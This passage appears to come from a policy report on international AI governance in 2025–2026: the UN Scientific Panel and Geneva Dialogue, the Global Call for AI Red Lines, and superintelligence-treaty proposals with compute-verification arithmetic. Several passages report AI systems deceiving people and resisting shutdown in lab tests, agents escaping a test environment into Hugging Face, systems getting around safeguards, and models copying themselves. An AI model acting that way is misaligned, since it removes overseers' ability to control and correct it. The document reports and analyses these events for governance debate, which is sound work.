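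Bengio's two roles create a difficulty. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argue that the panel's first report leaves open how the panel's independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". Without independence, they write, the panel would be hard to tell apart from the many interest groups in AI governance. In July 2026 Bengio told journalists that making recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. In September he asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI. Scientists are free to hold opinions on policy, but a government that dislikes the panel's findings can now cite Bengio's opinions to question whether the panel is independent.

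### What the first report concludes

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue. The members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. A fuller report will follow in 2027.

According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the launch, Ressa summarised the findings in three points: the pace of AI is not slowing, power over it is concentrating, and control "is not guaranteed". For the first, she cited Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI. The best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. For the second, she said that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China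 divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts China's share at roughly 15 per cent.

The evidence for the finding on control varies in strength. Researchers have observed some AI systems deceiving people and resisting being shut down, though in laboratory tests arranged by researchers. Bengio added that there are "still no known technical guarantees" that AI will follow instructions, norms or laws. This gap in knowledge is compatible with either a high or a low risk. He also said that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gave no probability or date. His examples were cyberattacks, biological risks and disinformation, mostly cases of misuse.

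The strongest language came from the co-chairs' personal statements. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa spoke of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species". Her statement came closest to the existential framing at the launch, but it carries less weight than a sentence that 40 scientists have agreed on. News reports blurred that distinction. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, wrote that scientists advising the UN had warned there was "no scientific guarantee" that AI would remain under human control, which is accurate but easy to misread as a forecast.

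Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 people from different backgrounds have to agree, the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, so the text moves towards the middle of the group's views. This makes the agreed findings credible, but it also makes the report a poor guide to how worried the panel's members are about the worst cases.

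The ban on recommendations became awkward within minutes, when an Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because the American government had just ended a hold on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the panel's role. Ressa said that the report had a box on Mythos and that the "prescribing" would happen in Geneva.

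### Geneva, 6–7 July 2026

The Dialogue could not prescribe anything either. Camelli and de Mooij describe it as a "non-negotiating format", and in January they had warned against two days of scripted national statements. They wanted governments to start work on a roadmap, including a common framework for testing frontier models with shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. Ressa also had doubts about what would follow. She told UN News (2026), "Now the question is, will its Member States move?"

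The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the meeting. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and civil society. Guterres opened it by warning against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future, a reference to people who let AI write software they do not check. He proposed a pledge on child safety, a global fund for AI and a capacity-building network, and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although states had expressly limited the meeting to civilian AI.

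None of Guterres's new initiatives dealt with loss of control. According to ITU, he took three points from the panel's report: the speed of AI's development, the concentration of power, and the persuasiveness of AI-enabled falsehoods and deception. Ressa's list included the first two, but her third point was that control is not guaranteed.

More than 1,500 written submissions had arrived in the six months before the meeting. One came from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank with a programme on advanced AI. Its *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argued that decisions in the next few years about AI's capability, deployment and oversight would shape life for decades, and that few of them were open to democratic debate between countries. The Centre presented an AI safety concern as a question of who takes part in decisions, much as the Simon Institute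 had in 2023. CCG and GNI (2026), two groups that work mainly on rights online, also chose safe and trustworthy AI as a priority and wanted the Dialogue to build on the panel's work.

Governments were the only group of respondents to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. "Safety" in such a survey covers deepfakes and faulty medical software as well as AI systems that escape human control, so the result does not measure fear of extinction. Even so, it shows a difficulty for the safety organisations at the UN, whose priority is common among the other groups that may attend the Dialogue but much less common among the governments that will decide what comes of it.

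The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe the US participation as working-level. The European Union sent Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, who asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

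The United States and China differed more clearly in what they organised around the meeting. In late June, the United States hosted a summit on chip and mineral supply chains, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a "pro-growth" approach to AI. El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Dialogue, joined the American supply-chain group. In mid-July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing presents as a way for countries to build up their own AI. Experts at a Brookings Institution discussion noted that it had no Western and few African participants, and saw it as more about appearances than clear commitments. Both powers are building groups of countries, but China also supports the UN process, while the United States mostly does not.

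Under the resolution, the Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary on their own authority, and it does not commit states to anything. López and Tammsaar said that bringing human rights into AI governance would take practical implementation, not new declarations alone. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought Geneva had given developing countries their first real opportunity to influence global AI governance, and that the panel's report had helped the UN move beyond capacity-building into safety, but others found the talks abstract.

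The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, says the panel's next annual report will inform that meeting. In the meantime, the panel plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well existing AI rules work, but none specifically on loss of control. The Assembly can extend or end both bodies when it reviews the Compact. Guterres, who has championed them since 2021, will have left office by then.

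### Can a panel settle a dispute about the future?

Supporters often compare the Scientific Panel to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988. The climate panel published its first report in 1990, and states agreed on a climate convention in 1992. Most of the damage its scientists described was still in the future, so a scientific body can help states act on a risk before the harm occurs.

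The climate scientists, however, could measure atmospheric carbon dioxide and had well-tested physics connecting it to temperature. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged AI's impacts harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in national strategic interests. Researchers can track the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, which doubles every four to seven months for software, according to the panel's report. But no accepted theory connects this trend to the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, let alone to extinction, so two panel members who agree on every measurement could still put that chance at one in ten and one in a million.

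The panel also has less time. At the rate given in the report, the abilities of AI agents would double about two or three times between annual reports. The panel calls this an evidence problem because governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. A scientific body that waits for firm evidence will therefore tend to be late in reporting the risks that most concern the safety organisations. A few companies also hold much of the evidence and are not required to share it.

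The AI panel has one advantage over the climate panel: resolution 79/325 gives governments no say over its wording. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, and oil-exporting states have used this to dilute them. However, their lack of involvement also gives governments less of a stake in the AI panel's report. A government that has approved a sentence about climate change finds it hard to disown later, whereas any government can call the AI panel's report the opinion of 40 individuals.

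The best argument for the panel is that it can settle smaller disputes on which the larger one depends. Until the summer of 2026, people disagreed about whether AI agents ever break out of a test environment. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, within weeks of the panel's warning that control was not guaranteed. Scientists from US allies, China and developing countries can establish what happened in such a case, and a government will find their account harder to dismiss than one from a company or a campaign. Ressa said the members' national differences had turned out not to be the hardest part. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that the report's 40 authors came from all five UN regional groups.

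People who agree on the facts must still decide how much risk to accept, as the dispute over regulation between Bengio and Michael Kratsios of the White House showed. The experts at the Brookings discussion disagreed on whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of AGI. If a government is waiting for such evidence, more research alone will not change its position.

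The panel could still narrow the dispute by stating in advance which results would change its assessment, such as a model copying itself outside a test without help, or safeguards withstanding every serious attempt to break them. This would fall within its mandate because it is a scientific judgement.

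## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025–2026

In September 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre founded by Stuart Russell, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. The UN General Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a month earlier, but neither can forbid anything, because the Panel may not make recommendations and the Dialogue does not negotiate.

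Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting, according to its launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The Greek news site InfoCom (2025) reported that she linked the call to a wider demand to end Big Tech's impunity. The meeting was a far more prominent venue than a side event, though Ressa did not speak for any government.

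### The text and its signatories

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is under 200 words long. Its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen many dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. They write that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and that developers are giving them more freedom to act. They add that many experts expect it to become harder "to exert meaningful human control in the coming years". They ask for an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

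That left 15 months. UN members had needed about 20 for the Global Digital Compact, which has no enforcement mechanism at all.

More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the call by its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. By late July 2026 the campaign counted over 300 people, over 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers among its signatories. PauseAI signed as an organisation, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, signed as an individual.

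The list of signatories is unusually broad. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Kate Crawford, known for her work on AI's present harms, and the director of Reporters Without Borders. Several leading Chinese scientists signed, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, but their companies did not. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large models, signed as a company.

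The best-known politicians who signed the call had left office, so its political support was weaker than it looked. A former president can help arrange meetings at a country's UN mission in New York but can't instruct its diplomats.

### Why the text leaves out extinction

The organisers hesitated for a long time over whether to use the word "extinction". Soon after the launch, they explained publicly that including it would have kept most of the former leaders and organisations from signing, and that they wanted the broadest and most influential coalition possible. Advisers and early signatories had also told them that policymakers and the public find the loss of human control more concrete than extinction.

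They also had a substantive reason. In most of the worst scenarios, people lose control of AI before anything irreversible happens, so a rule that keeps AI under control would also reduce the risk of extinction. Deliberate misuse is the main exception, since a group that used AI to engineer a pandemic might have full control of the AI. The text names that danger separately.

This account is good evidence of what the organisers intended, but weaker evidence that the word would have lost them most of those signatures, because they gave no figures. Hinton and Bengio had already signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the organisers hardly needed to omit the word for them. The omission probably mattered more to the politicians and rights advocates, whose names made this list different from earlier ones.

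Some supporters were disappointed. One thought the most important red line would be on superintelligence, because bans on particular weapons or on self-replication might not restrain a system far more capable than people. The same supporter worried that avoiding the subject would reinforce the impression that superintelligence isn't a serious concern. An organiser replied that a ban on self-improvement would cover the systems that come before superintelligence. The supporter was not convinced, because AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, and a person who rubber-stamps an AI system's decisions would hardly slow it down.

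Other supporters defended the omission, arguing that extinction is more speculative than the loss of control that would precede it, and that the word "extinction" invites comparisons with science fiction.

The campaigners were partly open about their fear. In his endorsement, printed beside the text, Russell calls advanced AI potentially the most significant event in human history and asks world powers "to ensure it is not the last". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article supporting the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, refers to "a substantial risk of extinction". However, the signatories endorsed only the short text.

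### Present harms and future ones

The organisers also widened their coalition by starting with harms people already suffer. Their press release described recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI as "early glimpses of far greater dangers". The call itself mentions the manipulation of children, disinformation and human-rights violations in the same sentence as engineered pandemics.

This brought in signatories that rarely join statements about advanced AI, including ChildSafeNet, the Nigerian digital-rights group Paradigm Initiative and the Center for Digital Democracy. It also gave governments an easier place to start. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said that governments and companies should protect children without waiting for 193 states to agree on a framework (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from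 AI harm*).

But as with the Simon Institute's similar argument in 2023, the connection is looser than the phrase "early glimpses" implies. A government could protect suicidal teenagers from chatbots without doing anything about agents that escape their developers' control. Mass unemployment fits even less well, since the signatories list it as a danger but none of the campaign's example red lines covers it.

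A longer list of red lines also gives more governments a reason to object. A government that might accept a ban on self-replicating AI could still refuse the whole list because of its surveillance programme or its autonomous weapons. If states can choose among the items, they will probably begin with child safety, which hardly any government opposes.

### How a red line becomes a rule

The organisers do not endorse any specific red line, and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. By July 2026 they offered ten examples:

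- **For people who use AI:** bans on delegating nuclear launch decisions to it, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, on social scoring and mass surveillance, on passing AI off as a human being, on sexual abuse material and hidden manipulation of children, and on manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion.
- **For AI systems themselves:** bans on the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, on systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that nobody can shut down immediately once people lose control of them.

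Child safety and superhuman persuasion are missing from the examples InfoCom listed at the launch, so the organisers seem to have added them later. Because the organisers endorsed none of the ten examples, people could sign without settling their differences. The 300 signatures therefore do not show that every signatory supports a ban on autonomous weapons or any other specific ban.

To turn any of the proposed red lines into a rule, states would need a definition, a test, an authority to apply the test and a consequence for breaking the rule. Autonomous self-replication is one of the easier cases, but states could still disagree on all four.

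#### Definition

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends that regulators first mark out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. "Power-seeking" is hard to define this way because an AI system may need more computing power for a harmless task, while a system copying itself is easier to identify.

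If a company sets its service to start more copies of a model on its own servers when demand rises, that is clearly acceptable, since engineers chose the rule. An agent clearly crosses the red line if it copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there after its developer orders it to stop. The case is harder when someone tells an agent to keep a website online and it makes an unrequested backup of itself in the company's own account, because a person approved the goal but not the copy.

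States would also have to choose between banning the ability to self-replicate and banning only the act. The campaign's example covers systems "capable of" replicating themselves, which is the stricter choice. Supporters pointed to a laboratory demonstration in which existing models had copied themselves, so a ban on the ability might apply to products already on sale. The United States and China have the most to lose from that and would probably prefer to ban only the act. A country with no frontier developers would lose little by accepting the wider ban. The words "significantly improving" would cause another dispute because, as the disappointed supporter said, a state could claim that an engineer's signature at the end of an automated process counts as human authorisation.

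#### Test

Evaluators could give a model the opportunity to copy itself in a closed environment, to find out both whether it can and whether it tries to without instructions. A good result would be only partly reassuring, because malicious users keep searching for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The test also carries some risk, since OpenAI's agents escaped from one in July 2026.

The more political question is who must prove that a system is safe or unsafe. The article on the OECD's site would put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do with nuclear power plants, whose operators must demonstrate a very low chance of failure before they start. It considers whether the makers of current language models could prove that their systems will stay within a red line, and concludes that "probably they cannot". Applied literally, this standard would keep most of today's leading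 models off the market. States with large AI industries would want the opposite rule, under which a developer may release a model unless evaluators find a violation. Developers could comply with that rule much more easily, but it would give the public less protection against failures the evaluators did not anticipate.

#### Authority

The organisers propose that national regulators license advanced systems and order audits, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency develops common methods and checks compliance. According to InfoCom, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of the campaign's two lead organisers, wants an independent institution "with teeth". The US government has rejected centralised international control of AI, and American and Chinese companies would fear that inspectors might pass their secrets to rivals. Developing countries would ask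 how many inspectors would come from them.

Once people have downloaded an open model, someone can modify it to copy itself, and inspectors may then have no company to visit. A state would have to decide whether the original developer is responsible.

#### Consequence

A fine is of little use after an irreversible loss of control, so the main consequence has to come before release, when a developer must redesign or abandon a model that fails. It is much less clear what should happen when a government refuses to enforce the rule on its own companies. Other states could complain to the Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto any sanctions. Emmanuel Macron suggested another penalty in November 2026, arguing that access to markets should depend on accepting common principles on AI security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.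 Europe could try this without US consent, though the United States would probably treat it as a trade barrier.

#### The precedents

The organisers cite past treaties as proof that an agreement on AI red lines is possible, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which rivals negotiated during the Cold War. A supporter objected that the convention was a bad example because it had no verification and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The organisers answered that this history was why they had asked for verification and enforcement. Their list now also includes the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

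That is a better precedent for an AI agreement, but compliance would be harder to verify because anyone can keep a hidden copy of an AI model, whereas inspectors can weigh and burn a chemical. The organisers also cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which the largest military powers refused to join.

The most common objection is that red lines would "stop innovation". Communications of the ACM reported that Iliadis asked about this on stage at AI Safety Connect in New York. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and compared AI with nuclear technology, where diplomacy had averted the worst. He also said that the Call represented "a very strong consensus", which was true among its signatories, but no government had yet endorsed it.

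### The timetable and what became of it

The signatories ask for red lines that are operational and enforced by the end of 2026. The organisers' plan for that date, explained on the campaign's website, was less ambitious. Its last step is either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a ministerial statement that launches them. The campaign has missed both targets and is further from the signatories' target than from the organisers'.

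| Step in the organisers' plan | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| States endorse the first red lines at the New Delhi summit | February 2026 | The declaration never uses "safety" or "risk" |
| The Scientific Panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | None given | It plans briefs on other subjects |
| The Global Dialogue lists red lines in an outcome document | July 2026 | It negotiated no text |
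| A resolution or ministerial statement opens the way to a treaty | End of 2026 | Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions in late November |

Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the Geneva meeting ended with calls for adaptive governance, narrower digital divides and a move from abstract ethics to implementation, but its summary does not mention prohibitions.

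The campaign's organisers say that they have talked to diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months, with representatives from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) explains that the organisation built part of its 2025 Athens Roundtable, held in London, on the campaign. A UNESCO network of civil society groups and academics also set up a subgroup on red lines.

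Some of the organisers' claims about the campaign's results call for caution. They write that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, came up "independently" at every workshop. But all six are among the campaign's own examples, and the campaign brought the participants together. The organisers also name JD Vance and Pope Francis among leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails since the launch. Vance had attacked excessive regulation at the Paris summit, and Francis died five months before the campaign began.

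Guatemala came closest to adopting the demand. Two days after the launch, its foreign minister suggested red lines to the Security Council, all of which appear among the campaign's examples. However, Chinese and American scientists had proposed similar limits in Beijing in 2024, so the ministry could have drawn on that proposal instead.

#### What other governments asked for

Larger countries made a different request a year later, in September 2026, when 22 leaders, including those of Canada, Germany, Australia and Singapore, endorsed a statement initiated by Finland and Norway. They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). A capability threshold is a measured level of ability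 that triggers a duty or, as here, a meeting, but it does not forbid companies to exceed it. The leaders did not specify any thresholds, and the United States and China did not sign, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times).

Canada, Singapore and the European Commission supported that statement and had also sent people to the campaign's workshops, so the campaign may have had some influence. But the leaders themselves attributed the statement to AI systems that had recently got around safeguards and into real-world systems. In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had warned that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis. CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had said at the campaign's launch that it aimed to prevent potentially irreversible harm before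 a major incident. The order of events supports Chatham House's warning, because governments did little in response to the campaign in February and July and much more after the summer's incidents.

The campaign's choice of vocabulary has held up better than its timetable. In September the leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called for a US-China pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to ensure that humans "remain in control", according to Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*. This language is too common to credit to one campaign, since the Global Digital Compact already mentions human oversight. But it supports the organisers' judgement that governments find control easier to talk about than extinction. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said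 that people must heed warnings of an existential risk but asked only for global principles and standards, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety*.

France produced the closest thing to a red line on AI behaviour. Under the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral promised to plan ways to interrupt their models, and evaluations are to cover loss of control. These commitments resemble the campaign's example that people must always be able to shut AI down. However, the promise is voluntary, and the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI*.

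Two weeks later, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That period would end in November 2027, almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists elements of the framework, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, but no prohibitions. The summit in Barbados where he spoke did not aim to produce binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

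By December 2026, the campaign had no agreement, and no government was publicly leading negotiations on one. Governments are now discussing common tests and capability thresholds, which are much closer to CeSIA's fallback plan of harmonising companies' risk thresholds than to a list of prohibitions.

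## Proposals for a superintelligence treaty and an international AI agency

In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for an international AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Only states could create such a body, and his advisers decided not to recommend one for the time being. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) cites his remarks and contains a draft treaty to ban AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power. The draft leaves states to negotiate an agency to enforce the ban. Other groups have since made similar or bolder proposals, most of which go well beyond what governments have asked for at the UN.

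### Six proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would lift only once the public strongly supports the work and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and keep control. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatories, including Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Statement is only one sentence long, which left people as politically opposed as Bannon and Rice little to disagree about.

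ControlAI wants a prohibition that applies to everyone worldwide. Its campaign page does not describe a treaty, but its staff wrote a longer plan, *A Narrow Path*. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, the plan begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty for all UN members and an agency similar to the IAEA.

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes catastrophe as the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of general AI, possibly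 for decades. The researchers admit that the political will for this does not exist.

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly convened an expert panel on AGI, which included Yoshua Bengio and reported in May 2025. The Council dates from 1992 and consists of all former presidents of the Assembly, according to *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025). The panel thought that AGI might well arrive within five years, according to slides from The Millennium Project (2025), a futures research group. It wanted the Assembly to consider an observatory to give early warning, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether a UN agency was feasible. A separate letter with a similar aim, described in Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, asked willing states to draft a convention with one part on today's narrow AI and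 another on AGI.

Former presidents have contacts and prestige but no authority over the UN. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence* nevertheless reported the panel's findings as a warning from the United Nations. Glenn (2025) writes in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* that the Council discussed the report at a dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. The dinner suggests that the Council had access to the UN, but it is not evidence of influence. The Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue three months after the report, but states had already promised both in 2024.

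The newest of the six proposals is a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, set out in *The Essential Convergence* (2026) by Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The group launched it in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the day the UN's Global Dialogue opened there.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who decides | How others check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
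| ControlAI's campaign | Developing superintelligence anywhere | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| PauseAI's treaty | Training general AI beyond GPT-4's level without a guarantee of safety | A new agency | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | No penalty for states |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that advances general AI | United States and China, each with a veto | Chip registers, inspectors, intelligence services | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
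| Report for the Council of Presidents | Nothing until states agree on a convention | General Assembly | Observatory and certification | Not stated |
| Compact on extreme AI risks | AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or irreversible loss of control | Mainly importing states | Tests before release, incident reports | Loss of customers or insurance |

### From superintelligence to a number

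ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ban would have to take effect before a company built such a system, but neither definition includes anything inspectors could measure at that stage.

The Statement's two conditions are also hard to apply. It doesn't specify who would declare that scientists agree or that the public is willing, so a government eager to continue could claim that both conditions had been met. Even its supporters describe it differently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium, whereas Stuart Russell, a signatory, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of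 AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

Treaty drafts use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know this figure in advance, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. MIRI's draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval above 10²². PauseAI sets its limit at 10²⁵, but also covers models that have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or that their developers expect to exceed GPT-4's abilities. PauseAI also suggests requiring its proposed agency's approval for any training run of a model with a billion parameters. Many laptops can run a model of that size, so the agency would have to oversee far more than frontier AI.

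By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models using more compute than MIRI's limit would allow. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using these models, but developers could add only small amounts of further training. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to get below an agreed limit.

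The MIRI draft also restricts research, including the teaching and publication of prohibited work. Without this restriction, a limit on computing power would weaken every year, because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to about a third annually. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers to check that they had stopped prohibited work. MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse such powers, but argues that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since others would see a large increase in surveillance with little benefit.

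### An agency's work, step by step

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 100,000 advanced chips for 90 days in a country that has joined an agency similar to the IAEA.

Under MIRI's draft, the country would first have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The country would also report the planned training run, including its code, data and expected number of operations. States make similar declarations to the IAEA, which monitors over 700 nuclear facilities.

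Inspectors would then check the declaration. They could count the chips, read the power meters and install cameras and seals, much as the IAEA does with its 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. PauseAI's agency would also test the finished model before its release. Inspectors also need to look for undeclared sites. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after other states passed on intelligence about hidden plutonium, and an AI agency would need similar tips from intelligence services and whistleblowers.

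A company could cross a threshold by using too many operations or by producing a model with dangerous abilities. Inspectors could compare the number of operations with the limit, but they would have to judge abilities from test results, which experts may interpret differently. The MIRI draft would let the agency's technical staff pause a run if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour.

The agency would next **convene states**, the step that 22 governments asked UN members to explore in September 2026. At the IAEA, a board of 35 countries considers suspected breaches and can report them to the Security Council. MIRI's draft gives this role to an Executive Council of the United States and China, which could admit other countries. Scher and colleagues modelled the council on the IAEA's board, but no member of that board has a veto. The United States and China could also amend the treaty for all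 members without a vote by the others.

The United States and China could each block inspections too, including on their own territory, because inspecting a suspected secret site would need the consent of both. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI's researchers based this provision, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it. The researchers expect each power to rely on its own intelligence services as well, which is realistic but leaves smaller countries dependent on what the two choose to share.

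The last step is responding to a violation. The IAEA cannot punish anyone. The Security Council has imposed sanctions on Iran, but a permanent member could veto action against itself. PauseAI's proposal has no penalty for states. MIRI's draft allows any member to act alone as a last resort by launching cyberattacks, seizing chips or carrying out military strikes on data centres, even in countries that never joined.

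Scher and colleagues justify such strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members would agree not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but this agreement would not bind a country outside the treaty. If that country had nuclear weapons, a raid on one of its data centres could start a war. Whether the raid is worth that risk depends on how likely one thinks it is that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and MIRI's researchers think it very likely.

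### What an inspector could confirm

The compute for the imaginary company's training run is a simple multiplication:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Each of the 100,000 chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100. If utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice, is 40 per cent, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, it performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is about 310 times MIRI's limit and 31 times PauseAI's.

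An inspector could confirm the number and type of chips and how long they ran. Utilisation is harder to establish, although power use gives some indication. Because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, the inspector could still be confident that the cluster performed at most 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That limit assumes a standard 16-bit number format. The same chips work about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so a treaty must also specify how to count operations.

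The inspector cannot tell from the total what the operations were for. The company might have trained one large model, or ten models with 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations each, or spent half the time answering customers' questions. Network traffic would help distinguish training from answering questions, because training needs much faster connections between chips. To confirm that the company had trained only the declared model, the inspector would need logs or a rerun of part of the work. The calculation also leaves out any other data centre that contributed to the same model.

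Scher and colleagues think that states can easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and can probably find those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000. The choice of limit determines how much these small clusters matter:

| Limit | Time for 100,000 chips to reach it | Time for 1,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
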